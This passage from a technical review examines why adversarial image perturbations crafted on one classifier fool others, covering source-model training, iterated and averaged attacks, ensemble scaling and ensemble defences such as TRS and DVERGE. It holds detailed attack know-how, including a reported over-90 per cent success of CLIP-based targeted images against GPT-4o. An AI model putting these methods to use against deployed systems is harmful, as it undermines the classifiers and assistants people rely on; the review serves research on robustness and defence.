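| Input-gradient regularisation | 0.139 | 95.0 | 67.9 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.185 | 94.1 | 69.8 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 97.1 | 52.1 |
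| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 0.219 | 98.4 | 77.3 |

Input-gradient regularisation gives the clearest evidence that smoother source models produce examples that transfer better. It made the source much smoother while hardly changing the cosine similarity between source and victim gradients, and transfer on CIFAR-10 rose by 14 points. Label smoothing also made sources smoother, but it cut the cosine similarity by two-thirds, and transfer fell by 28 points. A smoother source therefore doesn't help if its gradients are poorly aligned with the victim's.

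Neither quantity is enough to rank the source models. Both input-based penalties produced smoother networks than SAM, but examples from the SAM-trained networks transferred better on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNette. Combining SAM with either penalty gave better results on ImageNette than any single method.

Zhang and colleagues propose that adversarial training reduces alignment because the source model learns from altered images, many of which lie off the surface that natural images form. The data-altering methods support the general idea that changing the training data lowers alignment. They don't test the specific claim about leaving that surface, because pasting patches and softening labels change the data in other ways.

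Copying the victim's training method does not always give an attacker the best source model, even if different training data reduce alignment. Against a VGG-16 trained with CutMix, a source also trained with CutMix succeeded on 54.6 per cent of images, compared with 79.5 per cent for an ordinary source and 97.6 per cent for one trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation. Copying did help against a more strongly adversarially trained victim, raising success from 22.5 per cent with an ordinary source to 69.6 per cent.

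An attacker can also fine-tune the source to match a third model's outputs. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a source for one pass through the training data so that its class probabilities matched those of a separately trained "witness" network. The source's examples then transferred better under a wide range of attacks at 4/255. The aim was to make the two networks use similar features, but the procedure also smoothed the source. The average length of a ResNet-50's input gradient fell from 0.056 to 0.032 on unaltered images and from 0.453 to 0.171 on images perturbed with PGD. Ma and colleagues point out that training on another network's probabilities, rather than on single correct labels, tends to smooth a model. The improvement in transfer therefore can't be credited to shared features alone.

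### When to stop training the source

Researchers already knew that adversarial examples transfer better if the source model's training stops early. A common explanation was that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, so a half-trained network would resemble a slightly robust one. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested this explanation and found several results it doesn't predict.

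Gubri and colleagues trained source models on two altered versions of CIFAR-10 from Ilyas and colleagues' work, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust features. If early stopping improves transfer by avoiding non-robust features, examples from a source trained on the robust version should transfer less and less well after its initial learning, while those from a source trained on the non-robust version should keep improving. Instead, transfer from both sources peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and declined after each peak, as it did for a source trained on the original images. Gubri and colleagues also trained victim models on the altered datasets, and the same early-stopped source worked best against both kinds of victim.

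These tests alone might not be decisive, because the altered datasets separate the two kinds of feature only approximately. But the timing of the peaks suggests another cause. In the standard schedule, the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, drops to a tenth at epochs 50 and 100. For each of nine victims, the best source came from between epochs 51 and 55. When the researchers moved the drop to epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it. When they kept the learning rate constant, transfer levelled off instead of declining. If a gradual build-up of non-robust features caused the decline, transfer should have fallen in that case too, unless learning those features requires a lower rate.

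Gubri and colleagues connect the peak to sharpness, which is how quickly the training loss rises as the parameters change (smoothness concerns changes to the image). At a high learning rate, each update overshoots, and the parameters bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. When the rate drops, they begin to descend, and sharpness falls abruptly. With further training, they settle into a narrow hole where the loss is lower but, on this account, the network's representation is too specific to transfer well. Sharpness slowly rises again as transfer declines.

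If sharpness is the cause, a training method that keeps it low should make early stopping unnecessary. SAM keeps sharpness low, and source models trained with it transferred well even after full training. RFN, a version of SAM that keeps the loss low over an unusually large neighbourhood of the parameters, beat early stopping by up to 47 percentage points. Its models were about as accurate on unaltered images as ordinarily trained ones, so better accuracy doesn't explain the gain.

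Flatness in the parameters might help by aligning the source's gradients with those of other networks. SAM made Zhang and colleagues' sources only a little smoother with respect to the image, but it improved this alignment with networks trained by every method they compared. They speculate that a SAM network behaves like an average of many trained networks, so attacking it is similar to attacking several sources at once.

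### Architecture, size and accuracy

Researchers have found no architecture or size that is consistently the best source. VGG networks did best in early work but not against commercial services, and deeper ResNets were not reliably better or worse than shallower ones.

Differences in training may explain some of these conflicts. Vision transformers had a reputation as poor sources, but developers usually train them with heavy data augmentation, which reduced alignment in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. To test whether this made transformers worse sources, the researchers compared standard versions of two transformers with versions trained with SAM. They generated examples with PGD at 16/255 and tested them on six convolutional networks, some of them adversarially trained.

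| Source | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 80.2 | 60.6 |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 80.7 | 39.3 |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 73.7 | 55.0 |

The less accurate version of each transformer was the better source by at least 15 points, so architecture alone does not determine how well a transformer works as a source. The standard versions were pretrained on a larger image collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet with augmentation, whereas the SAM versions were trained from scratch without augmentation. The comparison therefore does not show whether the gain came from SAM, the lack of augmentation or the smaller dataset.

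The results also go against the idea that networks which generalise better produce examples that transfer better. Among Zhang and colleagues' convolutional networks, those trained with strong augmentation had the smallest gaps between training and test accuracy but were the worst sources. Accuracy must still matter up to a point, since a network that has learned nothing about the task has no useful gradient.

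### Robust sources in 2025

In their December 2025 experiments, Awad and colleagues also used adversarially trained versions of their four source networks. The table gives the average accuracy of the ordinary and robust victims after the attack at 16/255, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Source architecture | Ordinary victims, ordinary source | Ordinary victims, robust source | Robust victims, ordinary source | Robust victims, robust source |
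|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 28.5 | 23.6 | 49.0 | 11.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 45.1 | 8.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 40.0 | 28.2 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 21.7 |

Adversarial training improved every source against ordinary victims, but only by 3 to 12 points. An ordinary EfficientNet-B0 was still a better source than a robust DenseNet-121, so the choice of architecture mattered about as much as adversarial training. Against robust victims, the improvement was 27 to 38 points, in line with what Springer and colleagues had found for the ResNet-50.

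Awad and colleagues used only one training budget, 2/255 in the L∞ norm, so their results can't show whether transfer peaks at a particular budget. A perturbation that uses this whole budget on a 224 × 224 image has an L2 length of about 3, thirty times the budget that worked best for Springer and colleagues with the logit loss. The comparison is rough because the two norms allow different perturbations, but it suggests that the 2025 sources were trained past the best budget. If so, less robust versions might have beaten ordinary sources by more against ordinary victims. The modest gains are compatible with the earlier work, where sources trained well past the best budget still beat ordinary ones.

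The exceptions also fit the trade-off between smoothness and alignment. The ordinary source did better than the adversarially trained one in five of the 32 pairs of source architecture and ordinary victim. Three of these pairs came from the same family: DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base. Models in the same family probably already have well-aligned gradients, so adversarial training can reduce their alignment more. Awad and colleagues did not measure gradient alignment. They propose instead that robust networks rely on whole parts of an object, which many networks recognise. In their example, a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 responded to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one responded to feather texture and patches of background.

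Zhang and colleagues varied the training budget in tests on commercial services and found that transfer peaked at a small budget. At an attack budget of 8/255, examples from an ordinary source fooled Baidu's service on 30.0 per cent of images. The rate rose to 38.2 per cent for a source trained with a budget of 1 and fell to 22.2 per cent for one trained with a budget of 5. Alibaba's service showed the same rise and fall. These results contradict Mao and colleagues' finding that adversarial training had no strong relation to transfer against such services. At an attack budget of 16/255, the source trained with a budget of 5 did better than the ordinary one on Alibaba's service, with 60.0 per cent against 52.2, so the best training budget seems to depend on how much the attack can change the image.

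### Predicting transfer without the victim

An attacker can measure a source's accuracy, white-box success, smoothness and parameter sharpness without access to the victim. Demontis and colleagues' V also requires only the source, but measuring it involves training the source repeatedly. Gradient alignment requires the victim's gradients. Zhang and colleagues calculated how strongly four of these properties correlated with transfer, for four victims and three attack budgets on each of two datasets.

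| Property of the source | Requires the victim? | Correlation with transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | −0.26 to 0.29 |
| White-box success | No | −0.16 to 0.20 |
| Smoothness | No | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| Gradient alignment | Yes | 0.59 to 0.92 |

The low correlations for accuracy and white-box success are partly due to the choice of sources. The researchers deliberately kept both properties at acceptable levels, so neither varied much between source models.

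Smoothness and alignment together explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in transfer success, and adding the other two properties raised this by at most 5 percentage points. The combination matters most for large perturbations. With ResNet-50 as the victim on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation size of 16/255, smoothness and alignment each explained about 57 per cent of the variation alone and 88 per cent together. At 4/255, alignment alone explained 83 per cent and smoothness alone explained 29 per cent, probably because the gradient changes less over a short distance.

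Without access to the victim model, an attacker has to rely mainly on smoothness, which alone explained between 17 and 60 per cent of the variation. It may explain less for a new source, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated their regressions on the same sources they fitted them to. All the sources for a given dataset also had the same architecture, so the figures measure how well these properties distinguish training methods, not whether they could help an attacker choose between, say, a DenseNet and a transformer.

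Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring a source's alignment with other models the attacker has trained, which stand in for the victim. They justify this by the triangle inequality for angles, but that guarantees very little when gradients are nearly orthogonal. If a source's gradient is 60 degrees from a stand-in's, and the stand-in's is 82 degrees from the victim's (a cosine of 0.14), the angle between source and victim could be anything from 22 to 142 degrees. The support for the method is therefore empirical. Excluding input-based methods, SAM had the best overall alignment with the stand-ins, and SAM-trained sources also aligned better than ordinarily trained ones with VGG-16 victims trained in six different ways.

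## Why can a stronger attack on the source transfer worse?

An attack that takes more steps is more likely to fool the source network, but Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that its examples fooled other networks less often. They used four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception-v3 with different random seeds, an Inception-v3 with a different activation function, and Inception-v4. On each network, they perturbed 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, taking either one FGSM step, 20 smaller steps, or 20 steps towards the class the network gave the lowest probability. The table gives averages in per cent. The last column includes only images that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

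| Attack | Error on source | Error on other networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM | 66 | 51 | 54 |
| Iterated FGSM | 76 | 46 | 39 |
| Iterated, least likely class | 99.5 | 31 | 12 |

Part of the 15-point gap between the first two transfer rates probably arises because each rate is computed only over images on which the attack fooled the source, and one-step FGSM fools the source on fewer images, which are presumably easier to fool. Over all images, the gap is 5 points, and between the two copies of Inception-v3 it is 1 or 2 points.

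The evidence is clearer under a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if it pushes the correct class out of a network's five most probable classes. Iterated FGSM succeeded on 74 per cent of images on the source, compared with 47 per cent for one step. On other networks, it succeeded on only 17 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for one step. The least-likely-class attack is a poor test of the number of steps, because it is a targeted attack that the researchers scored as untargeted.

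### Overfitting to one network

Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterated attacks overfit to the source's parameters. In ordinary training, a model overfits when its parameters fit noise in the training set. In an attack, the pixel changes correspond to the parameters and the source models to the training examples. An attack on Inception-v3 can adjust 268,203 pixel values to raise the loss of a single network.

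We can write the source's loss as

L_s(x + δ, y) = C(x + δ, y) + R_s(x + δ, y)

where C is the average loss over all networks trained for the task and R_s is the remainder peculiar to the source. The attack raises the sum, whichever part the increase comes from. A victim's loss contains C but has a different remainder. A single gradient step can follow R_s only roughly, whereas many small steps can follow its bends.

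If this explanation is right, transfer should eventually fall as an attack continues, and it should rise if the attack averages over something that changes R_s but not C. Extra steps should also reduce transfer less when the attack uses more source models.

The evidence on longer runs is mixed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks that accumulate gradients may transfer less well after about ten steps. But in Zhao, Liu and Larson's targeted tests, going from 20 to 300 steps increased success for most pairs of networks, especially with the logit loss. Those attacks also used momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, which may have limited overfitting. Even so, a long run doesn't necessarily overfit. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude from their 2026 benchmark that optimisers that converge faster tend to transfer better.

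The number of steps also affects the length of the perturbation. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, unless the value reaches the limit of the brightness range. In an attack with ten steps of 1.6, a value moves by the full 16 only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If one step goes the other way, the value moves by only 12.8. Iterated perturbations are therefore usually shorter in the L2 norm, and Mao and colleagues found that this norm matters greatly for transfer to commercial services. Some of FGSM's advantage may come from its longer perturbations.

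### What happens when an attack averages its gradients?

Momentum averages over the points that the attack passes through. It adds each new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to the sum of the earlier ones and uses the sign of the total:

gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + ∇ₓL(xᵢ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)‖₁

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign(gᵢ₊₁) )

With the common momentum decay factor μ = 1, the attack weights every gradient since the start equally. DI randomly resizes and pads the image, which adds an average over sizes and positions. TI averages over shifted copies of the image, and an ensemble attack averages over networks.

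The benchmark tests all of these at 16/255, with ten steps for the iterated attacks. The table gives average error rates (%) for three convolutional victims, four transformers and five defences. The source is ResNet-50, except in the last row, where the attack also uses the three convolutional victims as sources. DI, TI and the ensemble attack all include momentum.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Convolutional | Transformers | Defences |
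|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| DI | 98.7 | 64.8 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| TI | 97.8 | 47.9 | 18.5 | 37.7 |
| Four sources | 99.4 | – | 54.4 | 50.4 |

Iterated FGSM transfers worse than one-step FGSM, but adding momentum to the iterations fools both the source and the victim models more often than one-step FGSM does. A higher white-box success rate therefore doesn't always mean worse transfer. Perturbation length can't fully explain these results, because one-step FGSM already uses nearly the greatest length the budget allows, and momentum still transfers better. Part of momentum's gain over plain iteration may come from length, since its successive steps agree in direction more often and so add up to a longer perturbation.

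TI fits the overfitting account less well. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) set out to maximise a weighted sum of the losses on many shifted copies of the image. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, this would take 441 gradients per step. They assumed that a small shift of the image leaves the network's gradient almost unchanged, so one gradient can stand in for all of them. Each copy's gradient must still be shifted back to line up with the original pixels, so the attack averages shifted versions of that one gradient. This amounts to blurring the gradient and adds almost no computation. In practice, TI removes fine detail from the perturbation without gathering any more information about the network.

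Dong and colleagues' blur (TI) helps mainly against defended models. With momentum and Inception-v3 as the source, it raised average success from 14 to 30 per cent on eight defences, but only from 44 to 51 per cent on five ordinary networks. They used a wider blur for the defences, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. They attribute the difference to defended models relying on different parts of the image from ordinary networks. In the benchmark, TI transfers worse than momentum alone to ordinary transformers, but raises success against DiffPure from 13.3 to 32.3 per cent. Averaging can therefore make an attack less dependent on one network and still work better against some victims than others.

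Other work supports the view that many attacks work mainly by averaging. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, likens transforming the input to augmenting a training set. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) tested simple baselines with the same input transformations and number of gradients as several more elaborate attacks. The baselines did better, which suggests that averaging over transformed inputs mattered more than the mechanisms the attacks' inventors had proposed.

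*Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats each transformation followed by the source network as one member of an implicit ensemble. Increasing the number of transformed copies per step from 10 to 101 generally improved transfer, but some attacks gained little. If several copies produce nearly the same response in the network's early layers, their gradients add little new information. One source can be enough if the transformations are varied enough. In the benchmark, OPS with ResNet-50 alone fools the four transformers on 94.8 per cent of images on average, far more than the plain four-source attack.

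### When random resizing reduces transfer

Averaging over resized images should help less if the source's gradient has little model-specific noise to remove. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found that resizing can even make transfer worse in that case. They ran a momentum attack with and without DI on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained network, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, of four ordinarily trained victims.

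| Victim | Ordinary source | Ordinary source with DI | Adversarially trained source | Adversarially trained source with DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |

The two cases differ in whether the source was adversarially trained. For every victim, DI improved transfer from the ordinary source and worsened it from the adversarially trained source, although the adversarially trained source still transferred better on average.

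Jiang and Chen explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Resizing changes the gradient's expected direction by a similar amount for both kinds of source, but it removes much more noise from a noisy source. Suppose the change of direction adds an error of 0.3 and averaging removes four-fifths of the noise. The total error then falls from 1 to 0.5 for a source with a noise of 1, but rises from 0.1 to 0.32 for a source with a noise of 0.1.

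The researchers call this account only a candidate explanation, though their gradient measurements support it. They used a measure of how consistent a source's gradient stays near the original image to predict in advance whether DI would help for seven new ImageNet sources, and the predictions were correct. On CIFAR-100, where DI changed success by at most 1.5 points, the measure was right for only three of seven sources. It also had no demonstrated advantage over knowing whether the source was adversarially trained.

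### How does transfer grow with the number of sources?

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, extra optimisation improved transfer more when the attack used four sources instead of one, as the overfitting account predicts. Averaged over four single sources and eight defences, replacing one-step FGSM with a ten-step momentum method raised success from 14 to 20 per cent. When they attacked all four sources together, the same change raised it from 21 to 46 per cent, a gain about four times as large.

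The first-order formula for gradient alignment shows how this can happen even when gradients are nearly orthogonal. Suppose that all networks have gradients of equal length and that every pair has the same cosine c. The average of T source gradients then has a cosine with a new victim's gradient of

c√T / √(1 + (T − 1)c)

and a cosine with each source's gradient of √((1 + (T − 1)c) / T). With c = 0.02, a typical value for the ImageNet networks tested in 2016, these are:

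| Number of sources | Cosine with each source | Cosine with a new victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

As the number of sources grows, both cosines approach √c, or 0.14. The attack becomes weaker on each source and stronger on new victims, just as a larger training set narrows the gap between training and test performance. Pairwise cosines vary among real networks, so one source that is better aligned with the victim can improve transfer more than several others.

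Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured this growth with up to 64 source networks. They made targeted examples from 100 images at a budget of 8/255 and tested them on seven networks that were not among the sources. Success followed

success rate = α · log T + C

so each doubling of the number of sources added about the same number of percentage points. The slope α depended on the victim's architecture, and results for small ensembles varied widely with the choice of sources. The formula must fail eventually, since success cannot exceed 100 per cent. With CLIP image encoders as sources, the researchers also reported more than 90 per cent success against GPT-4o, then a current commercial model.

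The same paper proves that the average loss an attack achieves over all networks approaches the best achievable loss, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The theorem assumes that the sources are independent draws from one population of networks and that the attack converges to the best perturbation as T grows. The researchers acknowledge that their networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, do not strictly meet the first assumption. The theorem also does not imply the logarithmic formula, which they fitted to the measurements.

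They also found that averaging can work poorly with many sources. With up to 30 networks, the averaged gradient shrank towards zero under an ordinary momentum attack, and they report that the optimisation stalled. Nearly orthogonal gradients would cause this shrinkage, but the momentum attack rescales the gradient and uses only its sign, so a small gradient alone should not stall it. The researchers recommend CWA, an attack that encourages the sources' gradients to agree. In the 2026 benchmark, however, which used only four sources, CWA fooled the transformers on an average of 39.7 per cent of images, compared with 54.4 per cent for plain averaging.

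An attack doesn't have to use every source model at every step. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), the average success rate across eight victim models was 45.2 per cent with four sources and 40.6 per cent with three. An attack that seems to have selected three of the four sources at each step also reached 45.2 per cent. Using different networks over the course of the attack apparently matters more than using all of them at each step.

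### Does diversity among the sources help?

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give a theoretical argument for diverse sources. They define an example's transferability error as the amount by which its average loss over a population of networks falls short of the highest average loss possible within the budget. If f is a network's score, y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and the loss is (f − y)², then

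average loss = (average f − y)² + variance of f

They call the two terms vulnerability and diversity. Increasing either one while holding the other fixed reduces the transferability error. They conclude that an attacker should choose sources that are both strong and diverse, though maximising both is difficult.

The equation supports this advice less than it appears to, because the variance is over the whole population, not over the chosen sources. A higher average loss also doesn't always mean that more networks are wrong. Suppose the correct label is +1 and two networks each score an example −0.5. Both are wrong, and the average loss is 2.25. If their scores were −2.5 and +1.5 instead, the average loss would rise to 6.25, but only one network would be wrong.

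Yao and colleagues also bound the transferability error, using a term that measures how flexibly the losses of N sources can vary across inputs. For fully connected networks with l layers, this term is at most

(√(2l · log 2) + 1) · B · W / √N

where B limits the size of the input and W is the product, over the layers, of the largest weight norm among the sources. The result assumes that neither the activation functions nor the loss can change faster than their inputs. Quadrupling the number of sources halves this limit, and smaller weights lower it too. The full bound adds another term, which allows for sources that are not independent of one another.

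The limit is too loose to predict a transfer rate. With ten layers, a weight norm of 3 in each and B = 1, an attacker would need about 78 billion sources to bring the limit down to 1. The theory also assumes that the victim comes from the same population as the sources. In the benchmark, attacking four ordinary networks instead of one raised success against an adversarially trained victim only from 40.6 to 43.4 per cent.

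## Can models be trained so that examples do not transfer between them?

Comparing already trained networks is a weak way to test explanations of transfer, because the networks differ in many ways at once. A more direct test is to add a training penalty that removes a shared property. If the property causes transfer, transfer should then decrease. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers tried this with gradients, non-robust features and internal features.

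In most of these experiments the networks were not independently trained, because they were trained together with a penalty for being similar. The results can show that transfer is avoidable, but not that separate training avoids it. Transfer may also decrease because the networks have become harder to fool with any attack. We therefore need to know whether attacks still work on each network alone, and whether a perturbation computed on all of them at once still succeeds.

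### Pairs with orthogonal gradients

Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST. After each ordinary training step, they took a second step to lower one of three penalties:

orthogonal gradients: cos²(g₁, g₂)

opposite gradients: cos(g₁, g₂)

parallel gradients: −cos(g₁, g₂)

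Here g₁ and g₂ are the input gradients of the probability that each network gives to the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss points in the opposite direction in both networks, so this cosine equals their gradient alignment. The researchers also kept the two gradients about the same length, so that only the angle would differ between conditions.

The table gives the mean cosine on test images and the percentage of adversarial examples that fooled the other network, averaged over both directions.

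| Penalty | Cosine | Iterated FGSM | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 29.0 | 4.6 |
| Parallel | – | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Orthogonal | 0.00 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| Opposite | −0.91 | 46.1 | 47.5 |

Training pairs of networks to have orthogonal gradients cut transfer by about half and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.2 percentage points. Training them to have parallel gradients greatly increased transfer. These results are better evidence that gradient alignment contributes to transfer than a correlation observed in already trained networks would be. The networks with orthogonal gradients were still vulnerable to direct attack, since iterated FGSM apparently fooled the network it was computed on about 95 per cent of the time.

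The result for opposite gradients is hard to reconcile with the linear account. If two networks have opposite gradients, a small step that lowers one's confidence in the correct class should raise the other's, yet transfer was higher than with no penalty. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gradients were not perfectly opposite, or that the attack raised the second network's confidence to a peak and then lowered it by continuing past that point. The second suggestion is plausible because they used a very large L∞ budget of 1.0, and the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of how confidence changes that far away.

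They also trained pairs of networks whose gradients differed in length. When one network's gradients had length 0.1 and the other's 7, examples from the first fooled the second 77 per cent of the time, but only 14 per cent transferred the other way. The first-order formula predicts this asymmetry, but with lengths of 0.1 and 0.5, the rate was 82 per cent in both directions.

Orthogonal gradients give little protection against an attacker who has both networks, since a step midway between the two gradients keeps 71 per cent of the white-box effect on each network. Adam and colleagues put the figure at half because they did not account for the average of the two gradients being shorter than either one. Their experiments attacked one network at a time, so they did not test a joint attack.

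### Why low gradient similarity is not enough

Penalising gradient similarity worked less well on photographs. GAL, an earlier method, trains an ensemble so that its members' gradients point in different directions. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested GAL on three CIFAR-10 networks and found that more than 80 per cent of adversarial examples still transferred between two of them.

Even when orthogonal gradients remove the first-order effect, curvature can let a step of length ε raise the other network's loss by up to βε²/2, where β limits how fast the gradient changes. With ε = 0.5 and β = 8, the loss can rise by 1, which would reduce the probability of the correct class from 90 to 33 per cent. With β = 2, the probability cannot fall below 70 per cent. Orthogonal gradients therefore give much more protection when the networks are also smooth.

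*TRS*, whose bounds on transfer include both quantities, turned this into a training method. For each pair of networks, it adds to the classification loss

λₐ · |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b · max( ‖g₁(x̂)‖ + ‖g₂(x̂)‖ )

where g₁ and g₂ are now loss gradients and the maximum is over all points x̂ near the training image. The absolute value stops training from making the gradients opposite. The second term penalises long gradients throughout the neighbourhood, which indirectly makes the networks smoother.

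The table gives the ensembles' percentage accuracy under PGD computed on all members at once. The numbers in the headings are L∞ budgets for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Penalty | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine, and gradient length at the image | 73.4 | 30.2 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| Cosine, and gradient length nearby (TRS) | 93.0 | 85.1 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

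With the cosine penalty alone, the joint attack succeeded on essentially every image. The paper presents this as confirmation that dissimilar gradients don't guarantee low transfer. Strictly, the result shows only that an attacker with access to all the members can find a perturbation that fools the ensemble. This could happen even if examples computed on one member rarely fooled another. The result for GAL is more direct evidence about transfer.

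*TRS* reports that the full method produced low transfer between members, although attacks on individual members still worked at larger budgets. Unlike the orthogonal pairs, these ensembles became less vulnerable overall as well as vulnerable to different examples, since they kept much of their accuracy under the joint attack. This makes the cause of the low transfer harder to identify, because smaller gradients weaken every attack, including one transferred from an unrelated network. *TRS* also found that the smoothness term contributed slightly more to robustness than the cosine term.

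Smoother source models usually produce examples that transfer better, as Zhang and colleagues found. This is consistent with *TRS* because the victim models they tested were not trained to have gradients that differed from the source's. Smoothness makes the gradient at the original image predict the loss further away more accurately, which helps an attack when the two models' gradients align and hinders it when they are orthogonal.

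### Members that use different non-robust features

DVERGE aims at the features instead of the gradients. It alters images in the same way as Li and colleagues did for their non-robust training set, changing an image x_s of class y_s slightly until one network, j, represents it internally like an unrelated image x:

x′ⱼ = the image z within ε of x_s that minimises ‖hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(x)‖²

where hⱼ gives the activations in a randomly chosen layer. If x is a cat and x_s is a ship, z still looks like a ship, but network j tends to classify it as a cat. The change should therefore contain the non-robust features that network j associates with cats. Every other network in the ensemble then trains to classify z as a ship:

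minimise over network i: the sum over j ≠ i of Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, y_s)

The networks take turns, so each learns to ignore or reinterpret the features that the others currently use.

Yang and colleagues trained an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 to reduce transfer between them. At an attack budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), only 3 to 6 per cent of the examples that fooled one network also fooled another. The rate was 60 to 70 per cent with ADP, an earlier method that diversifies the networks' predictions. Mahmood and colleagues measured about 86 per cent between separately trained copies of larger ResNets at a similar budget. Yang and colleagues' method lowered the ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images from 93.9 to 91.3 per cent, and training took about ten times as long.

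Low transfer between members gave much less protection to the ensemble as a whole. The table shows accuracy at the same budget under three kinds of attack. In the two transfer tests, an image counts as correct only if the ensemble correctly classifies all of its adversarial versions (30 per image when the sources were ordinary ensembles).

| Ensemble | Unaltered images | Transfer from ordinary ensembles | Transfer from ensembles trained the same way | Attack on all members |
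|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary networks | 93.9 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Three, GAL | 88.3 | 39.8 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Three, DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 2.2 |
| Eight, DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| Three, adversarially trained | 77.2 | 73.2 | – | 48.2 |

A perturbation computed on all three DVERGE members left the ensemble with 2.2 per cent accuracy. The perturbation need not fool every member, because the ensemble averages their probabilities, but it evidently exploits weaknesses that attacks on single members miss. At a budget of 0.01, the ensemble kept 37.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 1.1 per cent for ordinary networks. DVERGE therefore made the ensemble less vulnerable to very small perturbations, but at the usual budget it mostly changed which attacks succeed.

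The fourth column is the most relevant to independent training. An attacker who trains a separate DVERGE ensemble reduces accuracy to 23.8 per cent, compared with 51.0 per cent for an attacker who uses ordinary networks. The penalty discourages shared weaknesses only within one ensemble, so two separately trained ensembles can still share them.

The fall in transfer is limited evidence for the shared-features account. Yang and colleagues point out that their altered images are a special kind of targeted adversarial example, so each network trains directly on attacks computed against the others. That training should reduce transfer whether or not shared features cause it. The evidence would be stronger if they had shown separately that the networks learned different features, for instance with Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment. The method also sometimes failed. In one ensemble of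 five networks, 79 per cent of one member's adversarial examples still fooled another, though that ensemble was trained with a larger perturbation budget than Yang and colleagues finally chose for that size.

### Decorrelated internal features

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, first tested whether networks with very different parameters share fewer adversarial examples. They trained pairs of networks on MNIST with a penalty that kept their parameters a set distance apart, and found no relation between this distance and how often adversarial examples transferred. A linear regression could still predict one network's late-layer activations almost perfectly from the other's.

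Their next experiment penalised that relation. Let R² be the share of the variation in one network's activations that the regression predicts. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the penalty is

−log(1 − R²)

The penalty is 4.6 when R² is 0.99 and 0.9 when R² is 0.6. Because the regression can rotate and stretch the activations, the penalty still applies when two networks store the same features along different directions. In the pair that Wiedeman and Wang plotted, the R² between the main components of the two networks' features fell from 0.991 to 0.605.

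They report that transfer fell considerably for FGSM and PGD under both L∞ and L2 budgets, though it fell less for larger perturbations. Average accuracy on unaltered images rose from 94.5 to 95.4 per cent for convolutional networks and fell from 98.2 to 96.2 per cent for fully connected ones.

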